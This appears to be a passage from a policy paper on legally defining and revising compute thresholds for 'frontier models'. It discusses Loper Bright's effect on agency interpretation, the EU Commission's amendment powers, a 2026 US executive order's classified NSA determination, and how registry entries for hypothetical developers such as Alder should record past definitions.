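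Federal agencies also have less freedom to interpret a vague definition than they used to. Under Chevron deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, and an agency's reading now prevails only if the judge finds it persuasive. The paper gives the example of a dispute over the words "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that they covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small, but they lost because the court deferred to the department, whereas today the judge would decide which reading was better.

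If Congress required reports on "frontier models" without expressly letting Commerce set the threshold, a developer could bring the same kind of challenge. Expressly authorising Commerce to define the term would largely avoid that. But a power to change only the number of operations might not let Commerce switch to a different measure if compute stopped being useful. Congress could allow for this by authorising Commerce to revise the threshold, the counting rule and any additional measures, and by stating the purpose they must serve. Loper Bright concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't determine how much weight New York's courts will give to DIGIT's reading of the RAISE Act.

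The European Commission has express power to amend its threshold and to add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. This is quicker than passing a new law and leaves elected politicians with a veto.

The US executive order of June 2026 on sharing models with federal evaluators, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), takes a very different approach. Three departments develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order provides that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials. It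 isn't entirely clear whether "determination" means setting the level or deciding that a particular model has reached it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean the latter. On either reading, the director makes the decision and the criteria are secret.

Hickok acknowledges that publishing the test could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the secrecy keeps researchers, journalists and smaller companies from knowing what the level is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. The order also does not require an unclassified summary for Congress.

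A secret definition is tolerable in this order because the framework is voluntary and a developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. It would be a poor basis for duties on third parties such as Hazel, which couldn't find out which models were covered. The government could keep the test secret and still publish the result, for instance by marking V-55 as covered from a certain date, but the order doesn't require this.

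Old entries have to remain usable, whoever makes the change. If a legislature raised the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2029, Tern would fall below it. Its entry should show which definition applied when Alder filed and when the duty ended. It should also keep the operation count, the chip-hours and the counting rule, so officials can apply the next definition without asking Alder to file again.
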